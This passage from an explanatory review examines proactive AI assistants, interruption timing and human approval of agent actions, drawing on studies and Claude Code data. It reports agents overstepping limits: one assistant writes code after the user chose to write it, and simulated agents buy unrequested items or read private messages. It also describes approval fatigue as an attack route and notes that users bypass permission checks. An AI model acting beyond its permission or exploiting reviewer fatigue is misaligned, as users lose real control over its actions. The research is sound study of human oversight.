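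In the companion article *Polite Personal Agents*, Schiaffino and Amandi (2006) extended the algorithm to also learn when a user wanted the agent to act on their behalf, and whether to interrupt them or leave a quiet notification. They changed the weights and lowered the certainty threshold to 0.2, which made it much easier for the agent to learn about less common situations. The new algorithm was right 70% of the time, compared with 60% for an agent that chose its behavior from its confidence alone. The gap was clearest for frequent problems about which the user wanted only a warning, because the confidence-based agent had learned a good solution and so suggested it or carried it out.

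For this comparison, Schiaffino and Amandi constructed 39 sets of interaction records from the preferences of 12 people they had interviewed. Nobody reacted to an agent in real time. The result therefore shows that the algorithm can recover people's stated preferences, provided their reactions match those preferences.

Schiaffino and Amandi also surveyed 42 people who had used software agents, even if only the assistants in Microsoft Word or Excel. Of these, 60% could identify situations in which they clearly preferred one kind of help to another. The other 40%, typically the least experienced, couldn't. So the new users an assistant knows least about may also give poor answers when it asks them directly how much initiative they want.

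### Choosing when to ask

An assistant can also make its questions less of a burden by choosing better moments to ask them. *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2008) compared four ways of choosing those moments with BusyBody, the program that learned when its user was too busy to interrupt. The study randomly assigned 44 Microsoft employees to one version each, which they used at work for two weeks. The results cover 37 of them, nine or ten per version.

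One version asked "are you busy?" at random, four times an hour by default. Another asked whenever it estimated a 25% to 75% chance that the user was busy. A third asked when the value of the answer exceeded the cost of the interruption, which Kapoor and Horvitz set at $2 for a busy person and $1 for anyone else. The last version used the same rule but could also set aside old answers that no longer fit and bring them back when they fit again.

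| When the program asked | Questions per day | Share answered "busy" | Accuracy after two weeks | Annoyance (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.4 | 73% | 65.8% | 7.4 |
| When unsure | 19.7 | 64% | 62.8% | 6.4 |
| When worth the cost | 16.2 | 63% | 71.0% | 6.2 |
| When worth the cost, reusing old answers | 4.7 | 47% | 69.8% | 4.9 |

The version that reused old answers asked each person 36 questions on average, nearly all in the first week. The random version asked 256 and predicted no better. So people find an assistant less annoying when it asks a few well-chosen questions early and then stops.

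The difference in annoyance is less certain than it looks in the table. The test comparing the quietest version with the other three only just passed the usual threshold ($p=0.049$). Every version also asked two questions an hour at random times so that the researchers could check its predictions, and users couldn't tell these from the rest. That adds about 16 questions in an eight-hour day, so the quietest group probably saw around 21 a day and the random group around 37. The accuracy figures are modest too. When asked at random moments, people said they were busy 73% of the time, so a program that always guessed "busy" might have done as well as any of these.

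Afterwards, 24 of 36 people said the program would be better if it asked questions only during a training period of a few days. Of the 11 who disagreed, five had used the quietest version. But 22 of the 36, including eight of the nine whose version asked when unsure, thought the training was worth the trouble if the program would later protect them from interruptions. So people can find questions annoying and still consider them worthwhile. One participant noticed that the questions became more annoying when life was more stressful, which an assistant could easily mistake for a lasting dislike of questions.

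A question is less of a burden if answering it is part of what the person is already doing. In an experiment reported in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught concepts to Simon, a robot with a humanoid upper body. They arranged colored paper shapes in pairs and told Simon whether each pair was an example of the concept. A "house" was a pink triangle above a square of any color. Simon could choose a pair to ask about, saying something like "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" It picked pairs on which its remaining guesses about the concept disagreed most, much as an assistant would to halve the range of Ines's possible cut-offs.

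Each person taught Simon four concepts, and Simon behaved differently for each one. It asked a question every turn, asked only under certain conditions, asked only when the teacher invited questions, or never asked. In all three versions with questions, Simon learned more accurately and needed fewer examples than when it never asked. People also preferred these versions, and found the robot more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach. But they liked to stay in control of the lesson, and constant questions reduced that control. An assistant could use the invited version with Ines by letting her open a list of its questions when she has a spare moment. It might then wait a long time for answers, because Ines, unlike Simon's teachers, has other work to do.

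### Unrequested help with programming

Recent experiments on unrequested suggestions have mostly studied programmers, because a code editor records everything they do. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested a chat assistant that offered bug fixes, explanations and new code without being asked. Sixty-one students each spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three versions of the proactive assistant, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

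The basic version waited until the user had been idle and at least 20 seconds had passed since they last interacted with it, then showed summaries of three suggestions. Another version could also preview a suggested change in the user's own code. The "persistent" version waited only 5 seconds, showed five suggestions at a time and lacked some of the instructions that guided the content of the suggestions.

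| Version | Gain in test cases passed | Preferred it to the ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent | 12% | 45% |

All three gains were statistically significant. The persistent version helped people about as much as the one with the preview, but they were far less likely to prefer it, and many called it distracting or annoying. They opened more of its suggestions than users of the basic version did (9.5 per task compared with 6.4) but copied fewer into their code (2.1 compared with 3.1). An assistant that treated opened suggestions as a sign of interest would have concluded that the persistent version was doing better.

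However, this experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from initiative, because only the new assistants could see the user's code. One participant called the ordinary assistant "pretty useless" because it couldn't see the code. A fairer comparison would give both assistants the same view of the code and let only one speak first.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a programming assistant, all built on GPT-4. The first helped only on request. The second sent messages and edited code unprompted. The third did the same but also showed a moving cursor and a note of what it was working on. Eighteen computer science students each completed three short programming tasks, one with each version. After each task, they rated how disruptive the assistant had been from 1 to 7. The researchers also timed how long the students took to read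 and understand each response.

| | On request | Unprompted | Unprompted, with visible activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption rating | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Responses taken in per task | 10 | 20 | 17 |
| Seconds per response | 34.5 | 19.8 | 18.7 |
| Total minutes per task | 5.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 |

People understood unprompted help much faster, probably because it concerned what they had just done. But they received more of it, and multiplying the time taken to understand each piece of help by the number of pieces gives a total of five to seven minutes per task with every version. This fits the finding that the versions made no significant difference to how long the tasks took. People found both unprompted versions more disruptive than the one that waited for requests. Showing the assistant's activity may have made the help less disruptive, but the difference between 4.6 and 3.8 could be due to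 chance.

The assistant could change the code itself, and some of this disruption came from those changes rather than from its suggestions. It once asked a participant which of them should write a line of code. The participant chose to write it, but the assistant replied "Great I'll do it" and wrote the line. Other participants complained that it asked them to confirm trivial changes, such as renaming a variable.

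### The cost of an interruption and the best time for one

Suggestions take time to read, and they can also disrupt what the user is doing. In their review of earlier research, Pu and colleagues report that interruptions harm people's memory, mood and work. Programmers spend significant time afterwards reconstructing what they were doing. Psychologists call this delay resumption lag, and it brings more errors and frustration. The disruption depends on how much the person has in mind when interrupted. At a task boundary, when someone has finished one step or is planning the next, they have less to forget and reconstruct. So Ines's assistant would probably do better to mention the Thursday clash just after she sends an email than when she is halfway through writing one.

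Pu and colleagues turned this research into rules for their two unprompted versions. The assistant could step in at a boundary, such as when the user ran the program, pasted in several lines or finished a block of code. It could also step in when the user had been idle for 30 seconds, selected some code for 15 seconds or written a code comment. These rules triggered 398 interventions. Users took up 53% of them and ignored or missed 35%. The other 12% were disruptive, meaning the user stopped to deal with the intervention, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or reversed it.

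Interventions at boundaries in the work generally worked well. Users engaged with 73% of those that followed a change of several lines and 67% of those that followed a run of the program. Interventions during idle time worked badly, because people who had stopped typing were often thinking hard. Users engaged with 69% of the interventions that followed a comment, but comments also misled the assistant, since some participants wrote them as notes to themselves. Disruption also varied with the stage of the work. Of the 55 disruptions in the experiment, 18 came while people were writing code they had already planned. Only four came while they were debugging, although debugging accounted for a quarter of all interactions.

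The exception was the boundary after finishing a block of code, where users ignored about half of the interventions. Many of these messages just acknowledged the new code and asked whether the user needed more help, so users may have ignored them because they were useless, even if the timing was fine. The evidence for boundaries also mixes the effect of timing with the effect of content. When someone runs a program and it fails, the assistant has both a natural pause and an error to talk about. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to send the same message at random moments, which Pu and colleagues didn't do. Their participants were also students on assigned tasks of up to half an hour, with no deadline or colleague waiting for the result.

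### When an offer hurts as much as unasked help

Unrequested help can also make people feel less capable. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this. Full-time workers in the United States read a short scenario in which they were preparing a presentation, then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". Their combined ratings measured how threatened they felt.

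In the first experiment, 761 people imagined receiving help that they had or hadn't requested, from either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor. They found unrequested help more threatening from both. The average threat rating rose from 1.83 to 2.83 for the colleague and from 2.37 to 2.70 for ChatGPT. The rise was smaller for ChatGPT partly because people already found its help more threatening than the colleague's when they had requested it.

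The second experiment, with 571 people, is more directly relevant to whether asking first is better. An AI add-on for PowerPoint either helped when asked, offered help and waited for an answer, or delivered a draft without being asked.

| The AI's help | Threat | Willingness to accept help | Expected usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 2.47 | 5.38 | 5.52 |
| Offered | 2.93 | 4.88 | 5.27 |
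| Delivered unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 | 5.38 |

Participants found an offer of help about as threatening as help given without asking. Calculated from the published figures, the true difference is probably somewhere between the offer being 0.2 less threatening and 0.4 more threatening. Asking first therefore did little or nothing to protect people's sense of competence. Participants who felt more threatened were also less willing to accept help or use the AI again, and Harari and Amir take this as evidence that the threat caused the reluctance. But participants answered all these questions about the same imagined scene, so some may have felt threatened because they already disliked the AI.

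The effect is small, as the way the help arrived explains only about 2% of the variation in how threatened people felt. The scenarios also differed in more than whether the AI asked. In the offer, the AI told participants to upload their data before it could begin, while in the unasked version it had already produced a draft, so the offer also meant more work for participants. And people can discard a draft they don't want, so the experiment didn't test actions that do real harm, such as sending an email to Ines's client.

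The type of task probably matters as well. Harari and Amir suggest that the same person may welcome unrequested help with something that isn't central to how they see themselves, such as cooking, but want help with writing only when they ask for it. If Ines is proud of how she handles clients, an offer to rewrite her proposal could hurt more than finding that the assistant has moved her check-in.

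### What a rejected suggestion shows

When Ines rejects a suggestion, she may dislike unrequested suggestions in general, or she may object only to this one's timing, content or wording. The experiments with programmers show that much of the variation in how people respond comes from the suggestion itself. In the study by Pu and colleagues, the same 18 people took up about 70% of the interventions after some events and ignored half of them after others, so a fixed liking or dislike of initiative can't explain the difference. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a few changes to the timing, number and content of suggestions halved the share of people who preferred the assistant that made suggestions.

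The way an assistant offers help also affects how people receive it. In *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 15 people outlined stories while another participant secretly played the AI. In one 45-minute session, the writers got unrequested sentences they could add directly to the story, and in the other they got questions and ideas to work out for themselves. The two styles traded off how much the AI seemed to contribute against how much the writers felt in control, although writers who found the suggestions inspiring could have both. A writer who rejected a finished sentence might therefore have welcomed a question at the same moment.

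But some people do dislike initiative itself. In Harari and Amir's experiments, people reacted worse to an offer of help than to help they had requested, even though the scenarios gave no reason to think the offer was badly timed or wrong. When Pu and colleagues' assistant intervened after an error, some participants welcomed it while others wanted to debug alone. So a rejection is only weak evidence that Ines wants less initiative, unless the assistant can rule out the other explanations.

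It can do this partly by choosing good moments. Suppose the assistant thinks Ines is equally likely to enjoy or dislike unrequested suggestions. If she enjoys them, she accepts 70% at a good moment and 35% at a bad one. If she dislikes them, she accepts 20% and 10%. A rejection at a good moment lowers the probability that she enjoys suggestions from 50% to 27%, but one at a bad moment lowers it only to 42%. Good timing therefore makes a suggestion less of a burden and the answer more informative.

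The assistant can also look at what the user does next. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, users of the basic version pressed a button to request suggestions 1.7 times per task on average, although the assistant was already offering them. If Ines dismisses a note about the clash and an hour later asks the assistant to find a new time for the check-in, the note was relevant but came too early. When a user ignored an offer of help during idle time, Pu and colleagues' assistant waited 30 seconds longer before the next one, whether the offer was irrelevant or just too early.

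Schiaffino and Amandi's later system let users give a reason for their feedback, so someone who got a quiet notification could reply that the agent should interrupt them next time. If the agent had seen only that the user hadn't acted on the notification, it might have decided to say less, even though the user wanted it to be more forward. Such replies should be optional, though, because giving feedback takes effort. Chen and colleagues' assistant had buttons to accept or delete each suggestion, which some participants liked but others found unnecessary or distracting.

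Even if a suggestion is well timed, sensible and politely worded, Ines may reject it because she wants more initiative rather than less. Most of these experiments can't distinguish the two because they compare unrequested help with help on request. Only Harari and Amir's second experiment compares offering help with giving the same kind of help unasked, and people in it were, if anything, slightly more willing to accept the help given unasked.

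## Experiments with people: how permission requests are answered

In the example of the client's email, when the odds were even that Ines wanted the email, asking stopped being worthwhile once she mistakenly approved 15% of the unwanted ones. In two experiments published in 2026, people approved an AI agent's dangerous or unrequested actions far more than 15% of the time.

### One dangerous command per session

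Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also makes Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, an automated check replaces most permission requests and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that compared this check with human review.

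Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

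Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted. It let 116 through, and the testers refused only six of those, so adding their approval to the automated check would have made little difference.

If Ines approved unwanted emails as often as the testers approved dangerous commands, asking her at even odds would be worth −14.3, only slightly better than the −15 for sending the email without asking. Asking gives little protection when someone approves nearly everything, though Ines can probably judge an email to her own client better than most people can judge a line of code.

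The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but some of it may have another cause. Testers who approve without reading get through requests faster, so they may have been overrepresented among those who reached 50 requests. About 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session, so repetition during the study can't explain most of the approvals.

### When people have something to lose

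The testers had none of their own files or money at stake. Someone who believes a test environment is disposable may see no reason to refuse a destructive command. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting auto mode. The comparison would favor auto mode if the chosen commands were ones it blocks especially well. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions.

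Older experiments give some idea of how much the lack of stakes matters. In *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019), 1,236 online workers answered a series of pop-ups, each controlling access to a short message. The workers were supposed to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each message they correctly accepted, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted one signed "Unknown".

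The smaller payment lowered the share of wrong choices by 12 percentage points, and the larger one lowered it by 14. Starting with 20 pop-ups instead of one raised the share by 16 points. The workers who started with 20 pop-ups also got "Unknown" messages less often, so part of that increase came from the messages being rarer. Ines would face the same combination, because a decent assistant makes many good requests and only rarely a bad one.

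Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, made the danger seem real. They paid people to review online games on their own computers, and one game's website told them to install a plug-in. The installation window named the publisher as Microsoft for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. With an ordinary window, 63% installed the plug-in from Microsoft and 61% the one from "Miicr0s0ft". Of the 53 people who installed the suspicious version, 44 couldn't pick out the publisher's name afterwards, so most had missed the clue rather than decided to take the risk.

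Participants saw this window only once, but they made much better decisions when they had to type the publisher's name before they could install anything. With that requirement, 60% installed the plug-in from Microsoft and 32% installed the one from "Miicr0s0ft". With the ordinary window, a yes had been almost no guide to whether the person would accept software from a suspicious publisher.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also cite a banking experiment in which two-thirds of the people playing a role ignored every sign of danger, compared with one-third of those using their own passwords. If real stakes halved the approval rate among Anthropic's testers too, they would still have approved 43% of the dangerous commands.

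### When most requests are harmless

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped paying attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use, but acknowledges that most of these are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all requests. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of the harmful ones and approves everything else would approve 99.9%. These rates are so close that researchers have to plant harmful requests to tell the two reviewers apart.

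Suppose the testers approved harmless commands at the same 97% rate. An approval would then multiply the odds that a command was harmless by only 1.12, while a refusal would multiply the odds that it was dangerous by 4.5. An assistant should therefore give much more weight to a single refusal than to a single approval.

Skimming can also be sensible. If reading a request properly takes Ines six seconds longer than glancing at it, and one request in 100 is bad, she spends ten extra minutes to catch each bad one. That is too long if the mistake is a wrongly moved check-in she can undo in a minute, but well worth it if it stops an email that would lose her a client. If only one request in 1,000 is bad, she spends 100 extra minutes to catch each one.

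Someone may read a permission request carefully and still approve a harmful action if the request leaves out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a developer whose agent requests permission to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. An assistant should tell Ines that it will "email the client to turn down Thursday at ten", because she couldn't know from "use the email tool" what she would be approving.

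### How fast people stop reading

In another experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues studied repetition using pop-ups that involved no risk. They paid 872 people to answer as many pop-ups as they could in five minutes. At first, "yes" was the only answer available, and a line of text showed how many pop-ups the person had dismissed. After two and a half minutes or about 22 pop-ups, depending on the version, that line changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early.

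Participants who noticed the line in the pop-up would get the same pay for less work, so those who missed it probably weren't indifferent. With the ordinary pop-up, only 14% pressed "no" the first time, and 61% never did. Highlighting the line in bright colors hardly helped. When people had to wait, trace the text with the mouse or retype it before they could say yes, between 43% and 73% responded to the line the first time.

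*Harder to Ignore?* (2014), a follow-up by the same team, varied how many pop-ups came before the change. Busse and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment. The table shows the share of people who noticed the new instruction immediately, calculated from the counts Busse and colleagues report for both experiments.

| Pop-ups before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Tracing the text, 2014 | Tracing the text, 2019 |
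|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

In the 2019 experiment, the median response time to ordinary pop-ups fell from 9.3 seconds after one pop-up to 3.0 after three and 2.0 after 20. So people stopped reading within a few minutes, which matters for an assistant that might send Ines 20 requests in a morning. Having people trace the text seemed to prevent habituation in the 2014 experiment but only slowed it in 2019. Tracing also makes every harmless request take longer, so an assistant should reserve it for actions that could do serious damage.

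These experiments showed people many pop-ups within a few minutes, but people also get used to them over weeks. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) summarizes a study that used brain scans, eye tracking and a field experiment, and found that people pay less attention to security warnings the more often they see them. In the field experiment, which Campus Technology's *Research* (2018) describes, participants installed three phone apps a day for 15 days. Some of the apps asked for alarming permissions, such as permission to sell the person's web-browsing data. When the warnings' appearance changed slightly, people paid more attention to them and heeded them 20% more of the time.

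People also bring habits from other software. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version looked like a software license agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. Polite wording and buttons that stressed the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of license agreements had taught people that they must accept to continue. The objection that participants had nothing at stake is weaker here, because these users cared enough about privacy to install a tool for it and the dialog was part of their ordinary use of that tool.

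The layout of the choices also affects consent. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026), a field experiment with randomized cookie banners, found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time when the design didn't steer them. Hiding some options behind extra clicks strongly changed what they chose. If Ines can approve with one click but needs three to refuse, she will approve some requests because refusing takes more clicks.

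### Each prompt uses attention that others need

If people learn to ignore requests in general, a pointless request does harm beyond the time it takes. Böhme and Grossklags (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, argue that each false alarm or unnecessary prompt leaves users with less attention for other prompts. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality, because it falls on someone other than whoever caused it. A developer loses almost nothing by adding a confirmation box, but the user becomes less likely to read the next box, which may come from another developer's program. Böhme and Grossklags therefore expect developers to overuse users' attention, and discuss remedies such as a tax on prompts.

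Because of the externality, Ines's assistant will ask too often if it counts only the time her answers take, even if all the requests come from that one assistant. Suppose a needless question about a newsletter takes 2 units of her time and makes her 1 percentage point more likely to approve an unwanted email without reading it. At even odds, each later request about an email is then worth 0.2 less. After ten such requests, the total loss from the newsletter question is 4 units instead of 2.

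Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested whether harmless notices make people careless about a warning they have never seen. They had 600 online workers sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs, and led them to believe that each picture came from a live website. After each picture, the workers had to click "continue" on a notice about their score. A security warning replaced this notice after the first picture for some workers and after the fifteenth for others.

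One warning closely resembled the score notices and asked for permission to see the user's location. About 25% of workers granted permission when the warning came first, and about 46% did after 14 notices. A request to install a browser extension also looked similar to the notices, but approvals for it rose less. Click-through rates did not clearly change for two warnings that looked quite different, though so few people clicked through them that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

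Vance and colleagues also checked whether the workers were tired. Some of them saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and they reacted no faster after 14 notices than at the start. If they had been clicking everything away out of fatigue, they should have dismissed the duck faster too. So the argument about shared attention seems to hold mainly for prompts that look alike. An assistant could protect its important requests by making them look different from its suggestions about newsletters, at least until Ines gets used to the new design.

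An attacker could exploit habituation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear users down with approval requests or mislead them with innocent-looking summaries. It also reports that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft recommends asking people to approve only actions that are uncertain or have larger effects.

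### Letting people write the rules first

Users could also avoid repeated requests by deciding in advance what the assistant may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two others. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar work and travel. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

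One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model let eight routine actions through and sent the other ten, including all those that overreached, to the participant. Members of the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

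| | Approved every action | Automated review | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Permission requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules allowed more overreach than those who had to approve each action, although they felt no less in control. They also got fewer requests, but it was unclear whether they saved time overall. The adjusted estimate was 13 seconds saved, with a 95% confidence interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use, since people write the rules only once.

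The 66.8% and 40.3% figures can't be compared fairly because the two groups didn't get the same requests. Participants who were asked about every action had to decide on all seven cases of overreach, while those who wrote rules decided only when their rule for that category was "ask". Someone firmly opposed to an assistant reading private messages could choose "never" and get no request to refuse. The remaining requests therefore went to people who were more open to the action from the start.

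But this selection can't account for the whole gap. The third group faced 245 cases of overreach. Their rules settled 46 of these automatically, and participants approved 133 of the other 199. Even if they had been asked about those 46 and refused them all, their approval rate would have been 54.3%. The share of all overreach that went ahead includes every case, so it avoids the selection problem. The adjusted difference in that share was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32).

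Recruitment is another weakness. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited 19 more for the rule-writing group alone, bringing it to 35. The late recruits may have differed from the earlier participants in ways that random assignment would have evened out. They didn't create the effect, because among the randomly assigned participants, the rule-writers still blocked 25 points less overreach than those who approved every action. But that comparison includes only 16 rule-writers, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points.

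Habituation is a poor explanation for this result, because the rule-writers approved more while getting fewer requests. They also spent about nine seconds on each request, compared with the two seconds people spent on a familiar pop-up. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan's data can't show whether this is why.

Some participants may have wanted what the assistant offered. Yan counted any action the task didn't require as overreach, whether or not the participant liked the idea. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, the approval rates fall to 32% for people who approved every action and 61% for rule-writers. A person who approves $12 of travel insurance may have decided it's worth $12. Approving one of Anthropic's dangerous commands is harder to defend, so the two experiments measure different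 kinds of mistakes.

The answers from the group asked to approve every action carried some information. People in this group allowed about 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of those that overreached, so a yes multiplied the odds that an action was part of the task by about 2.3, and a no multiplied the odds that it was overreach by about 10. But neither answer shows whether the person would have minded if the assistant had acted without asking.

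### What people meant by "ask"

The rules addressed that question directly, and people mostly kept the choice for themselves instead of granting the assistant initiative or ruling it out. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

Part of the reason may be that the categories were too broad. Before writing rules, participants judged two examples from each category, such as paying a small fee for something they had requested and buying an extra they hadn't requested. In 66 cases a participant gave different answers to the two examples, and in 53 of those the participant then wrote an "ask" rule. Someone who is happy for the assistant to pay the fee but not to buy the extra can't express this with one rule about spending money.

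But people also chose to keep deciding case by case when their answers had been consistent. In 22 cases a participant answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, but they chose the matching rule in only half of these. They had reason to be careful, since they didn't know what the assistant would try later, and "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task needed. But for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" even though "never" would have blocked only overreach.

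A single advance answer was also a poor guide to what some participants would later approve. In 56 cases of overreach, a participant had answered "never" to the related example but then chose "ask" as the rule. When the assistant asked, participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or found it harder to refuse a specific request than a general idea.

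Ines's assistant could misread this pattern in two ways. If she chooses "ask" for calendar changes and then approves 20 in a row, it might conclude that she no longer needs to see them, although she has said she wants to decide each time. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes a similar point about programmers, who may keep clicking "allow" out of habit or to keep their work moving, without wanting the system to make the same decision for them in future. The assistant could instead treat "ask" as a lasting refusal and never offer her a standing permission, although she may only have been unwilling to decide about the whole calendar at once.

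Yan suggests that an assistant respond to repeated approvals by proposing a narrower rule, which the user can confirm or reject. For example, if someone keeps approving messages to the same person, the assistant could offer to send those without asking but still ask about new recipients. After Ines approves several moves, her assistant could offer to move her check-ins with Tomasz without asking, as long as they stay in the same week. If she still chooses "ask" for something that specific and easy to undo, it is much less likely that she chose it because the category was too broad, and the assistant has better evidence that she wants to make these decisions herself.

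## Records of deployed assistants: what users approve, refuse and stop being asked

The testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had nothing of their own to lose. Most Claude Code users are working on real projects, where a bad command can do damage and a refusal delays work they want done. They approve 97% of the tool's permission requests, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. If Anthropic counted requests the same way both times, the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3%.

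The approval rate may have risen because Claude proposed fewer bad commands or because users read requests less carefully. The mix of requests probably changed too. Many users write rules that let routine commands run without a request, which removes the requests they were most likely to approve. That should have lowered the approval rate for the remaining requests, so whatever raised it must have had a larger effect.

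The ratios of 1.12 for an approval and 4.5 for a refusal combined this 97% with answers from a different group, the paid testers. Developers protecting their own code may be more careful than the testers. If developers refused half of all dangerous commands, an approval would multiply the odds that a command was harmless by 1.9, and a refusal would multiply the odds that it was dangerous by about 17.

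### Why plans draw more refusals

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. This is plausible because a developer may have to decide about dozens or hundreds of commands a day but presumably sees far fewer plans, and a bad plan can waste an hour of work.

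However, a plan also contains more to disagree with. Suppose a plan involves 16 decisions, the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, and one objection is enough to reject the plan. The chance that the user approves it is $0.97^{16}$, or 61%, which matches the approval rate for real plans. So people could reject 39% of plans without reading them any more carefully than they read commands. Decisions within a plan aren't independent, and few plans will have exactly 16 of them, but the gap between 3% for commands and 39% for plans is weaker evidence of careful reading than it seems.

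Users also lose little by rejecting a plan, because Claude hasn't done the work yet. Some of the 39% may be requests to change one step rather than objections to the whole plan. People who want to see a plan first may be people who like to check things.

An assistant can learn more from answers about plans. If users approve 97% of requests, each answer carries at most 0.19 bits of information on average, because the assistant could nearly always have predicted it. At a 61% approval rate the maximum is 0.96 bits, about five times as much. Ines's assistant could therefore show her one plan on Monday morning for all the week's calendar clashes, instead of sending a request for each. It should let her strike out single items, since rejecting the whole plan wouldn't show which move she disliked. If the assistant also stated in the plan that it would make the remaining moves without checking again,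 her approval would give it a small standing permission, limited to moves she had seen.

### What "don't ask again" reveals

Many Claude Code users have stopped some or all of its permission requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used a mode that skips all permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

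The 62% combines two very different choices. Clicking "don't ask again" once for a harmless command is weak evidence of how much initiative someone wants, while skipping every request gives the assistant nearly all control. The figure also counts anyone who has ever done either, so it doesn't show how many people did so regularly.

The rules are often very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any command to a programming language such as Python, which is almost the same thing, because Claude can write a Python program that does whatever a shell command could. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users, which would mean nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or only of users with rules, which would mean about half did. Either way, many developers gave Claude permission to run anything, probably because they were tired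 of approving the same few scripts.

When users click "don't ask again", it is hard to tell whether they want the assistant to take more initiative or just want fewer prompts. Suppose Ines values deciding on each routine calendar change herself at 1.5 units. If she gets two requests a day, each takes 1 unit of her time and attention, so she would rather be asked. If she gets 40 a day, each takes 3 units because the requests keep interrupting her other work, so she clicks "don't ask again" even though she values control as much as before.

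Her click does show something about how much initiative she wants, since she would now rather have an assistant that acts alone than one that asks 40 times a day. But she might prefer a third assistant that asks twice a day about the changes that matter. The assistant therefore shouldn't treat the click as evidence that she wants it to take more initiative with her email as well.

There is some evidence that people are avoiding permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Gusto, one of its business customers, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was leading engineers to bypass the checks entirely. In Yan's experiment, by contrast, people wrote their rules before receiving any requests, and most of the rules were "ask". The two groups also supervised different kinds of assistant, so the comparison is only suggestive.

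An assistant could learn more by checking again after the prompts have stopped. A month after Ines clicks "don't ask again", it could list the moves it has made and offer to go back to asking, with perhaps two requests a month. If she declines, she probably does want it to act alone, whereas if she accepts, she was mainly trying to get rid of the prompts.

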